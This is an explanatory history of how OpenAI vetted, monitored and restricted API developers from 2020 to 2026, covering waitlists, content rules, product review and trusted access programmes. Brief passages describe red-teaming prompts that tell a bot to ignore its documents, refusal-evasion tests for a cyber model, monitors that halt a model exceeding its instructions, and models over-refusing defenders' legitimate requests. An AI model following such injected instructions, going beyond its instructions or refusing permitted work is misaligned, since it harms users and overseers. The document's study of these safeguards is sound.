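It is unclear how large a change had to be before it counted as a new feature. Developers often improved a product by rewording its prompts, and reviewing every revision would have been impractical. But changing a few lines of a prompt could turn a customer service bot into a general chatbot without changing how the product looked.

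### Quotas, monitoring and red-teaming

Approved developers still had quotas. A rate limit would stop someone from sending too many requests in an hour, while a monthly quota could stop a product that had grown steadily for weeks. In 2022 OpenAI listed use-case reviews, token quotas and rate limits as ways to "keep a pulse on usage".

A developer who needed a larger quota had to ask for it, which gave staff a reason to look at the product again. Futurism reported that Jason Rohrer asked for more capacity. His request may have drawn attention to his site, Project December, though the newspaper article about it may have alarmed OpenAI more.

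Quotas could also interrupt products that nobody was misusing. In *How long does a quota increase take?*, a later forum thread, a company that spent more than $10,000 a month on the API reported that OpenAI had raised its quota several times without trouble, but that its latest request took four or five days. In another thread, *URGENT*, a developer whose voice apps for Amazon's Alexa had thousands of users a day had heard nothing a couple of days after requesting a higher quota. Someone else in that thread complained of "sudden cut-offs". The number of tokens alone does not distinguish a successful launch from an automated spam campaign, because both can exhaust a quota quickly.

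OpenAI also monitored the API for signs of misuse and "red-teamed" applications, meaning testers tried to make them misbehave. A tester might ask GPT Answers to ignore its documents and write an insult, then rephrase the request until it worked. Red-teaming made up for the main weakness of the video, which was that the developer had chosen the inputs. OpenAI did not report how many products it tested this way or how often it found a problem. OpenAI's current *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their own products.

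Monitoring was harder when one end user caused the trouble, because that person's requests reached OpenAI mixed in with everyone else's, so the developer's own logins and monitoring were important. On a later version of the form, OpenAI had developers confirm that they were sending end-user IDs, which distinguish one person's requests from another's.

OpenAI admitted in March 2022 that it had been slower to deal with some misuse when it had no clear policy on it. Staff could detect an unexpected use and still have to decide whether to forbid it, as apparently happened with sexual stories in AI Dungeon.

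### Launching without permission

Each developer had an API key, a secret code that identified their account whenever their program contacted OpenAI. Tingiris warns in a manual published by Packt that OpenAI could revoke the key immediately and without notice if a developer went live without approval. OpenAI could also block the account permanently. Any feature of the program that relied on GPT-3 would then stop working for its users.

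This was a severe penalty for a company with paying customers, but OpenAI could impose it only after discovering the launch. A popular product would generate a noticeable amount of text. One with 20 occasional users might generate no more than a prototype that five people were testing heavily, so OpenAI could not count users from the number of requests alone. It had taken about a year to act against Rohrer's site. The threat would also have done less to deter someone running a short spam campaign, who had no lasting business to lose and might have finished before OpenAI revoked the key.

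## Why the waitlist was removed in November 2021

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI announced that developers in supported countries could sign up for the API and start experimenting immediately. They no longer had to describe their plans on a form and wait for staff to read it. For about another year, products still needed OpenAI's approval before going live. OpenAI counted this review among the improvements that let it drop the waitlist.

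Three days earlier, on 15 November, OpenAI had renamed its use-case guidelines "usage guidelines" and added a section of content guidelines, according to its change log. The new section covered kinds of text in any product, whereas the older rules had dealt mostly with kinds of product, such as summarisers or chatbots.

OpenAI did not explain why it made both changes in the same week, but they complement each other. Someone who only uses the Playground has no product for staff to review, so rules about products hardly affect them. Under the waitlist, OpenAI had at least read what these users said they planned to do. Once anyone could join, it needed rules that also covered users who never submitted a product for approval.

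### Nine kinds of banned text

Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls that the company had no content policy when he arrived. It had a list of uses that it refused or allowed only on certain conditions. OpenAI wrote in November 2021 that its policies had always prohibited content such as hate speech. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI had banned harassment and radicalisation from the start but had not defined which sentences counted as either.

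The content guidelines named nine categories.

| Category | What OpenAI prohibited |
|---|---|
| Hate | Expressing or encouraging hatred of people for their identity |
| Harassment | Text meant to threaten, bully or harass a particular person |
| Violence | Glorifying violence, or celebrating other people's suffering or humiliation |
| Self-harm | Encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting, eating disorders and similar acts |
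| Adult | Sexually arousing text and promotion of sexual services, except sex education and wellness |
| Political | Campaign material and other attempts to influence the political process |
| Spam | Unsolicited text in bulk |
| Deception | False or misleading text, such as fraud and disinformation |
| Malware | Ransomware, viruses, programs that record what people type, and other harmful software |

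Some of these definitions were much broader than others. A novelist could use GPT-3 to write a murder scene but not a suicide scene, because OpenAI banned violent text only if it promoted or glorified violence, while the self-harm rule also covered depictions. Taken literally, the political rule would have stopped someone from using GPT-3 to draft a letter to a local councillor about a bus route.

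The rules applied to people who "knowingly" generated such text or let others knowingly generate it. OpenAI needed that word because GPT-3 often wrote false or offensive things that nobody had asked for. Without it, every factual mistake would have broken the rule on deception. But the word also made the rules harder to enforce with software, which can examine text but has little evidence of what the person intended.

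Researchers could still ask to use the API to study these harms or to build products that addressed them.

### Why adult content went on the list

OpenAI wrote that it banned adult content because its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". It did not argue that all such content was harmful. The ban, as stated, was provisional, since OpenAI said it intended to allow acceptable use in some categories as its filters improved.

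The problem had come up that spring with players' sexual stories in AI Dungeon. Adler writes in DT Next that, by one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were sexually explicit. After months of debate about how much freedom to give users, OpenAI prohibited all erotic uses.

Adler's explanation differs somewhat from the one OpenAI published. He writes that the company was less worried about erotica itself than about how attached people became to chatbots, and that volatile sexual exchanges could endanger people with mental health problems. He agrees that OpenAI lacked the tools to manage such uses safely, but a better text filter would not have addressed these concerns, because the same message might be harmless to one reader and harmful to another.

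Adler was writing in 2025 to argue that OpenAI had not shown it was ready to allow erotica in ChatGPT, and by then the mental health of chatbot users had become a public controversy. That may have affected which part of the 2021 debate he emphasised. But someone on OpenAI's developer forum had already given attachment as a reason for restricting open-ended chatbots.

A narrower ban would have been hard to enforce, judging by what happened to AI Dungeon. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says that OpenAI first changed its policy to prohibit text depicting the sexual exploitation of children, a change the game's makers supported. OpenAI gave them a choice between quickly building their own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex in general and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. They built their own. It flagged so many innocent stories that even players who accepted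 the rule had trouble playing, and it banned some players by mistake.

Some players lost their accounts over passages that the AI had written. The game's makers had trained their version of the model on stories that included unsafe material, and they say OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too. Their claim about OpenAI's model is plausible, since OpenAI acknowledged in March 2022 that it had not filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data as aggressively as it might have, because it had at first intended the model for internal research.

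In August 2021 the two companies reached a compromise. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes the game's announcement of it. When a player's request triggered OpenAI's filter, AI Dungeon would send the request to one of its own models instead of blocking it as it had before. This kept the text off OpenAI's system and let people keep playing, but it didn't help a player who was becoming unhealthily attached to a character. If attachment was OpenAI's main concern, the company could address it only on its own platform.

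OpenAI's filters took much longer to improve than the 2021 announcement implied. More than four years after the original ban, the company was still struggling to separate acceptable sexual text from unacceptable sexual text. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026, after investors and its own staff had raised safety concerns, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Testers had also run into technical problems, including difficulty removing references to bestiality and incest, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

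### The evidence for "safety progress"

OpenAI attributed the end of the waitlist to "safety progress" and named three technical improvements: models that followed instructions better, tools for more truthful answers to questions, and the content filter. The November announcement gave no test results for any of them. In March 2022, OpenAI added that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

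**Instruction-following models.** The Instruct models were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to do what people asked. VentureBeat's example was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. With the original GPT-3, developers often had to put several worked examples in the prompt to get the same result.

These models could make a well-meant product safer. If a developer tells a chatbot to discuss only mathematics, for example, the new models are more likely to follow that instruction. OpenAI reported in March 2022 that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred the new models, and suggested that this was partly because the models were less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. But developers might prefer a model simply because it takes less work to use.

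A model that follows instructions better is more useful to a spammer too. OpenAI noted in the same post that the "user" the model followed might be the developer or the end user. If their instructions conflict, the model could follow the wrong one. So the Instruct models probably reduced accidents, but they are little reason to think OpenAI could safely stop vetting the people who signed up.

Steve Tingiris used the Answers endpoint, which answered questions from documents, in his question-answering app. OpenAI published one result related to this endpoint. In March 2021, it reported that its partner Algolia had tested GPT-3 on 2.1 million news articles for a search product and found a precision of at least 91%, meaning that at least 91% of the results were right. Algolia also found that GPT-3 answered complex questions correctly four times as often as BERT, an older language model from Google.

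This was a customer's test of its own product, reported in a post that promoted the API. It measured how well the product found the right passage, which is only part of writing a truthful answer. The endpoint was also optional, and someone producing disinformation would have had no reason to use it. OpenAI later urged developers to replace the endpoint with newer techniques that gave better results.

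OpenAI wrote in March 2021 that it had set the content filter to "err on the side of caution", which meant more false alarms. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that the early version was "really, really inaccurate", although it was the best OpenAI had.

One of Adler's first projects was to adjust the filter's thresholds. Such a classifier scores how likely each piece of text is to be unsafe, and OpenAI chose the score at which to apply the label. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text. Adler found that better-chosen thresholds could improve compliance with OpenAI's policies while making the product easier to use, and he later worked on a replacement for the filter. The filter had therefore probably improved by November 2021, but he does not say by how much.

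OpenAI's announcement suggests that the filter was still weak. The company was testing more specific filters with some customers, and it banned adult content because its system could not classify it. By March 2022 it had classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, but said it was still difficult to classify individual outputs reliably.

OpenAI's strongest evidence that it could detect misuse was its statement that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It published this in March 2022, after it had dropped the waitlist, and did not report how many it had stopped before November 2021. There is also no estimate of how many it missed. Catching hundreds of people among tens of thousands of developers could mean that monitoring worked well or that misuse was common.

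It is also unclear how OpenAI discovered the sexual stories about children in AI Dungeon. Shevlane reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected them. The game's makers write that they noticed players publishing such stories and approached OpenAI themselves. OpenAI and the makers may have found the problem separately, but if the makers' account is right, OpenAI learned of one of its most serious cases at least partly from a customer.

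VentureBeat's coverage of the announcement also cited outside research. The Middlebury Institute had found that GPT-3 could write text capable of drawing people into far-right extremism, and a group at Georgetown University had used it to write disinformation, including tweets and slanted news articles. These experiments examined what the model could produce for people trying to misuse it, but did not test whether OpenAI would have caught someone doing this through an ordinary account.

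Even with weak tools, OpenAI could have been right to drop the waitlist if its filter was good enough that reading short application forms no longer added much. The forms had probably never done much to prevent deliberate abuse, since people could lie or, like Liam Porr, use someone else's access. The waitlist could keep someone out temporarily, but OpenAI learned far more about a person from their first week of prompts than from an application.

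### Customers, Microsoft and AI21

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to let people in, since GPT-3 was already a real business. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using it, and the API was generating 4.5 billion words a day, or about 6 billion tokens. At the prices OpenAI gave developers in its review form, that would have cost about $360,000 a day with davinci, the largest model, or $36,000 with curie. OpenAI's actual revenue would have differed because some users had free access, large customers may have negotiated discounts, and the company also charged for the text in prompts.

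These figures were eight months old when OpenAI dropped the waitlist. VentureBeat repeated them in its report because OpenAI had given no newer ones. In November the company said it had "tens of thousands" of developers, the same phrase it had used in March, so it is impossible to tell whether growth had sped up or had stalled and needed reviving.

The improvements that OpenAI presented as safety measures also helped it sell more. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) described the new features as part of a push to increase the number of uses for GPT-3. For example, a company's customer service bot is both safer and easier to sell if it keeps to the company's own documents.

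Earlier in November, Microsoft had announced its own way of selling GPT-3, the Azure OpenAI Service. It let businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, with extra security and more capacity. In Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, Altman said that OpenAI had long wanted a way to scale GPT-3 "as broadly as possible", which was the most direct statement of commercial ambition from OpenAI's leadership that month.

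But Microsoft opened its service only to invited customers who had well-defined uses and a plan for using the technology responsibly. It said it would adjust its safeguards as it learned from them. Microsoft, which had the largest commercial stake in GPT-3, therefore began with tighter admission than OpenAI had after 18 November. Large businesses expect to negotiate a contract anyway, so Microsoft lost less by making them wait. The Azure service may also have eased any shortage of computing power at OpenAI by taking on some big customers, but neither company gave this as a reason for ending the waitlist.

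The pressure from competitors is easier to see with AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that released the language model Jurassic-1 in August 2021. The largest version had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Anyone could sign up and use it at once. AI21 Labs said, "Unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone."

AI21 still limited how much text people could generate in its open beta. Developers who wanted to serve the public on a large scale had to apply for a custom model, and AI21 reviewed every application by hand. Training a custom model took as few as 50 to 100 examples, according to AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, so the review was probably a bigger obstacle than the technical work.

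AI21 Labs later relaxed this, and by August 2024 its *Responsible use* allowed developers to serve live users without further approval if they followed its rules. Some of these rules partly replaced a review. For example, unless they used a custom model, developers had to include at least 60 characters of their own text in every prompt, which prevented them from connecting a blank text box to the model. This restricted little, though, because "Please continue the following text in a natural, helpful way:" is 61 characters long and leaves the end user free to write about anything. Once a product had more than 100 users a month, its developer also had to give them a way to report harmful text.

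In November 2021, OpenAI adopted much the same arrangement AI21 had introduced three months earlier, with immediate access for experiments and a human review before a large launch. OpenAI's threshold was still stricter, because it required approval for any product with more than five users. No document shows that OpenAI was responding to AI21. However, Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that when another AI developer allowed a use without a particular safeguard, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. The reasoning was that a ban does little good if people can go to a rival. Adler thought this was reasonable up to a point, but warned that companies could keep undercutting one another.

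He was talking about which uses to allow and did not mention the waitlist, but the argument applies at least as well to whom to admit. Once anyone could get access to a model about as large as GPT-3 from AI21 in a few minutes, OpenAI's waitlist kept fewer people from using such models and sent some applicants to a competitor.

OpenAI's staff had disagreed about the pace of commercial use well before this. About a week after Adler arrived, Mira Murati, then his manager, told him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic. The group included two of the GPT-3 paper's three main authors, and others followed over the next two or three months. Adler, who heard about the dispute second-hand, understood that those who left did not object to selling AI itself but thought OpenAI had done it too early, partly because it lacked the technical means to govern how people used its models.

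If Adler is right, the staff who left had an objection close to the one that OpenAI said it had overcome by November 2021. Their departures may also have left fewer people at the company who wanted to go slowly. Adler does not draw that conclusion, and the staff who stayed were strict enough to ban erotica after months of argument.

### What people could check and what they could not

The March 2021 figures also suggest that staffing was a more practical reason for the change. A few people could review the products at a rate of one or two approvals per working day. OpenAI had about 180 people in December 2020, including about 30 on its applied team.

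People could not have read all the text itself. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 readers to read 4.5 billion words a day. Even if software had picked out 1% of the text for people to check, OpenAI would have needed 375 full-time readers, more than twice its staff. At 0.1%, it would have needed about 38.

False alarms mattered a great deal because reviewing harmless text wasted the time of the few people available to investigate real abuse. Any improvement in the filter, such as Adler's work on the thresholds, would have let the same staff monitor more users.

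OpenAI received far more applications to join the beta than products to review, and each application gave staff only a short description of an idea. A product review took longer but gave them a video, sample prompts and a list of safeguards. With limited staff, it made sense to stop reading beta applications and keep reviewing products, whether OpenAI cared more about safety or about sales.

The workload is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, and the choice of which check to keep is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI kept the product review, which a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to drop first, because products with paying customers use far more text than developers trying out prompts. In the same week, it also turned away business by banning adult and political content. But it opened the API to everyone before its filters could tell harmful sexual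 text from harmless, and without publishing evidence that its monitoring worked, which a company that cared only about safety would have had little reason to do.

OpenAI most likely removed the waitlist because it wanted more customers and had come to believe it could admit them without much additional risk. It may have been right about the risk. OpenAI could have tested this by comparing how often it had to stop people who joined before and after 18 November, but it has not published those numbers.

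## How pre-launch approval ended, and where vetting remains

OpenAI dropped the waitlist in November 2021 but kept checking products before launch for about a year afterward. During 2022 it shortened the check, then let developers launch without waiting for the result, and finally stopped asking them to register their products at all. OpenAI's change log covers each step in a line or two, and its forms and developers' posts on its forum provide some further details.

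### Four changes in 2022

On 3 March OpenAI wrote that it was working towards safety requirements that reduced risk while "minimizing excessive friction" for developers. On 9 March it reorganised its rules into "App Review" and replaced the long review form with a simpler one.

An OpenAI form from that autumn, headed "App Registration", required much less than the old one. Developers described their product in about two sentences instead of up to five lines. They still sent a video, but it no longer had to show how the product handled an irrelevant or inappropriate input, which was the only part of the old form that let staff watch a product deal with misuse. OpenAI also dropped the questions about sample prompts and the maximum length of text. Developers could point out safety features in the video, and they ticked a box to confirm that the product followed the rules. OpenAI may have made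 some of these cuts in October rather than in March.

On 2 June Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which listed approval before production as one safeguard that enforcement "may include", alongside rate limits, content filtering and monitoring. On 7 June OpenAI reorganised its own guidelines into categories of applications, each with its own requirements. The older guidelines had left much to the judgement of OpenAI's staff, with rules such as "We sometimes approve summarizers". Developers can check a list of requirements themselves, so this change probably made the next step possible.

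From 25 October, developers could launch as soon as they submitted the form, if their product followed the rules and sent OpenAI an ID for each end user. Staff still reviewed products, but they might now refuse one that already had paying customers.

In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer called the new process a kind of self-assessment and welcomed the end of "long delays". Another was wary of spending months on a product, releasing it, and only then finding out that they had misunderstood the rules, and wanted a way to ask questions before launch. A third wanted OpenAI to approve products in principle, which is roughly what the old review had done, though slowly.

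OpenAI ended registration on 9 November and would instead use "a combination of automated and manual methods" to look for violations. According to a notice that a developer quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse" and easier for developers. The October arrangement had lasted 15 days, too short for OpenAI to learn much from it.

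By then, OpenAI may have been falling behind on reviews. A developer in *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response* had waited close to two months for a reply, although OpenAI had once aimed for two business days. Another forum member explained that OpenAI had abolished the review the month before. One complaint is weak evidence of the typical wait, but it fits the other developer's memory of long delays.

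Three weeks after registration ended, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that people could ask about almost anything. OpenAI had spent two years refusing to let developers launch much the same kind of open-ended product. After ChatGPT's release, keeping similar products off the API would have done far less to limit what people could do with a language model. OpenAI has not said that the coming release influenced its November decision.

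### What OpenAI learned from actual misuse

The case for monitoring rests largely on what OpenAI had found by March 2022. It had stopped hundreds of people and groups, many of them for uses it had not prepared for, such as medical spam and racist role-play. It had aimed its rules and detection systems at political content and at malware written with Codex, its model for computer code.

Published tests of language models had not prepared OpenAI for this either. Some measured one narrow problem, such as whether a model associates certain jobs with men. Others grouped every kind of offensive text together as toxicity. The tests also tended to leave out erotic content, which OpenAI had found correlated with misuse.

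Pre-launch approval tends to miss unexpected misuse, because reviewers can ask only about the misuse they have thought of. Suppose a developer submits a tool that writes product descriptions for online shops, with a video of it describing shoes and lamps, and staff approve it. A month later, one customer uses it to advertise a pill that supposedly cures diabetes. Nothing on the form would have revealed this, and the developer may have been honest. But OpenAI's traffic might show hundreds of similar requests about the pill with the same end-user ID. Once staff know the pattern, they can also search for it in the traffic from every other product, including those they approved long ago.

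Monitoring can correct the rules as well, because examples from real traffic give staff something to write a policy about.

This doesn't show that the review was useless, because monitoring only finds people who got past the review or never went through it. It misses those who read the guidelines and gave up, and those who changed a risky product because staff asked them to. OpenAI still listed use-case review among its safeguards in March 2022, and wrote that each kind of intervention had limits.

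OpenAI later explained the change more fully to TechCrunch. *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, published on 1 March 2023, presented the end of the review as news, almost four months after the date in the change log. A spokesperson said OpenAI had ended the review because it had approved "the overwhelming majority" of the apps it vetted and because its monitoring had "significantly improved" over the previous year. OpenAI now investigated problematic apps by watching their traffic, instead of having developers queue for approval of an idea "in concept".

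The first reason is a fair argument about delay. If, for example, 95 of every 100 products pass (OpenAI gave no figure), 95 developers wait so that staff can stop five. But a high approval rate could also mean that the guidelines had already put off the worst applicants, or that staff had got developers to fix their products before approving them. Whether stopping those five justified the delay depends on how much harm they would have done, and OpenAI hasn't described the products it turned down. It also published nothing to support the second reason.

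OpenAI also had a commercial reason to end pre-launch approval. TechCrunch noted that automation would reduce reviewers' workload and, at least in theory, let OpenAI take on more developers. Microsoft had just invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which reportedly expected only $200 million in revenue in 2023. On the day the article appeared, OpenAI also opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told TechCrunch that one of the company's main concerns was "How do we become super friendly to developers?"

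### What monitoring cannot do

Monitoring can't prevent the first harm, because a problem has to appear in the traffic before anyone can find it. This may not matter much for spam, since closing an account after the first 500 messages would still let OpenAI prevent the next 50,000. It matters a great deal for a chatbot that encourages someone to hurt themselves, because finding the conversation the next morning may be too late. A filter that blocks text before the end user sees it can help, but only with harm it detects.

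Enforcement also became more gradual. Under the old system, a developer who launched without permission could lose access immediately and without notice. In its February 2023 policy, OpenAI wrote that it might first ask developers to fix a violation, and that "repeated or serious" violations could lead to suspension. This was more lenient toward developers who made honest mistakes, which would now be more common because nobody had checked their understanding of the rules.

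One such uncertainty came up in the thread about the end of registration, where developers asked whether they could build products in which each customer entered their own API key. Nobody there was sure. Previously, a developer could have submitted the product and got a ruling. The design would also make monitoring harder, because OpenAI would see many small accounts instead of a single product. One participant suggested that OpenAI might still notice many keys being used from the same internet address.

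In March 2023 OpenAI also introduced a 30-day limit on how long it kept API data, with stricter options for some customers. This was good for privacy, but staff who recognised a new kind of misuse would presumably have only about a month of old traffic to search for earlier cases.

### Who still needs permission in 2026

As of late 2026, most developers can launch a product on OpenAI's API without asking for approval. OpenAI still vets some customers in advance, usually by looking at who they are and what they intend to do, and seldom by reviewing a finished product.

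| Check | Person or organisation | Intended use | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist, 2020–21 | Lightly | Yes, briefly | No |
| Pre-launch review, 2020–22 | Lightly | Yes | Yes |
| National security and law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Services that pass on direct access to models | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| API organisation verification | Yes | Sometimes, for businesses | No |
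| Restricted cyber access | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Restricted biology access | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT's app directory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**National security and law enforcement.** Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's policy has prohibited the use of its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence without its "review and approval". The previous version, from October 2025, required approval for national security and intelligence but not for law enforcement, which it mentioned only in a list of areas where people had to review high-stakes decisions.

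OpenAI can also make exceptions to some of its other rules for particular partners. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and its permission covers only that partner and use, under those conditions. This resembles its case-by-case reviews in 2021, when approval covered only the product the developer had described. Those reviews applied even to summarisers, but OpenAI now reserves this treatment for unusual customers.

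The same policy requires approval for any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models, such as a website that sells access to several companies' models through one account. OpenAI states that an app does not need approval merely because one of these models powers its features.

The rule revives part of the old concern about public text boxes connected directly to GPT-3. If a reseller passes on access, OpenAI can learn little from its own identity checks about who is using the models. OpenAI may also have had competitors in mind. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the new requirement alongside clearer restrictions on using its models to train substitutes, and those restrictions are hard to enforce against someone using another company's account.

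OpenAI introduced identity checks on API customers in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that organisations had to supply a government-issued ID to unlock OpenAI's advanced models. As of late 2026, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a photo of the original document and a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Businesses may have to provide registration documents and describe their activities or intended use. Customers who fail verification can keep whatever access they already have.

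This check is stricter than the waitlist or the old review form in one respect, since neither seems to have asked for proof of identity. It is also less personal. Flowrite's founders believed they had got in quickly by emailing OpenAI's executives, but today staff can't manually override a verification result, and OpenAI won't discuss its reasons. However, checking a passport doesn't show what its holder plans to build, so the PhD student who ran Liam Porr's prompts in 2020 would presumably have passed.

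### Vetted access to cyber and biology capabilities

OpenAI examines people most closely where the first harm could be severe. In February 2026 it began offering vetted people wider use of its models for computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from a thief who has stolen it. Because the wording is the same in both cases, OpenAI uses information about the person to decide how much the model should help.

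The programme is now called Daybreak. Applicants explain what defensive work they want to do, and OpenAI weighs this along with their identity, the risks and how much they could contribute to security generally. For companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check of the business followed by an internal assessment of its suitability. Of the two tiers, Blue covers most defensive work and Red covers specialised work such as penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system with its owner's permission. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models had frequently refused many defenders' requests, so the vetting also benefits legitimate users.

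In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access through Daybreak Blue.

Everyone else would get a model that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get round its restrictions on cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, because Astra still didn't refuse about one in 12 of those prompts and an attacker can try again. It gives accounts it considers higher-risk a stricter version of the same model. In 2020, developers either had access to GPT-3 or didn't, and OpenAI had no stricter version for riskier accounts.

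Monitoring has also changed. For Astra, OpenAI described systems that check the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can automatically stop a task that looks unauthorised. They are mainly meant to catch cases where the model itself goes beyond its instructions. Stopping a task partway can prevent harm that a later review of traffic would only discover, but OpenAI acknowledged that it also interrupts legitimate work.

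Daybreak reverses the purpose of the 2020 review, in which developers sought approval to serve the public. Daybreak customers get approval for their own work, and OpenAI tells them not to use their access in customer-facing applications or share it with others. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an exception for approved partners such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which can build the restricted models into security products and services as long as their clients don't get the models themselves. OpenAI mentions possible safeguards, including identity checks, logging and human oversight, but no review of each product before its release.

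For biology, OpenAI focuses more on the applicant's institution. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission, and the customer may do only the kinds of work in its approved application. False answers are a breach of contract, and the customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The 2020 forms also asked for promises, but they were far less specific about developers' later obligations to OpenAI.

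GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences, has its own application. According to *Request access*, OpenAI looks for research with a clear public benefit, a named person responsible for safety, and strict control over which employees can use the model. Applicants then go through a government ID check. Under OpenAI's older *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions get more detailed answers on subjects that could be used for good or harm. The models still block help with weapons, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse.

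These checks would be hard to replace with monitoring alone. OpenAI can see a laboratory's questions but not its experiments, and suspending an account doesn't take back an answer that someone has already read. Vetting can still fail, because a trusted employee can misuse an institution's access, which is presumably why OpenAI asks about insider threats.

### Finished products in ChatGPT's directory

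The closest equivalent to the old pre-launch review is OpenAI's review of apps that developers want to list inside ChatGPT. OpenAI requires a verified developer identity and runs automated checks before a developer can submit an app. OpenAI's *App submission guidelines* require apps to suit a general audience that includes 13-year-olds, and allow OpenAI to remove an app it later finds in violation.

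The review can be slow. A developer in the forum thread *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?* submitted an app in December 2025, got an acknowledgement in January and received a rejection on 2 March. A developer in the same thread could tell from a test account's activity that somebody had tried the app many days before the decision arrived. So reviewers seem to use the product themselves, which gives them better evidence than a developer's video. But the review only controls what appears in ChatGPT. A developer whose app fails can generally still offer it on their own website, using the same models through the API, without asking OpenAI first.
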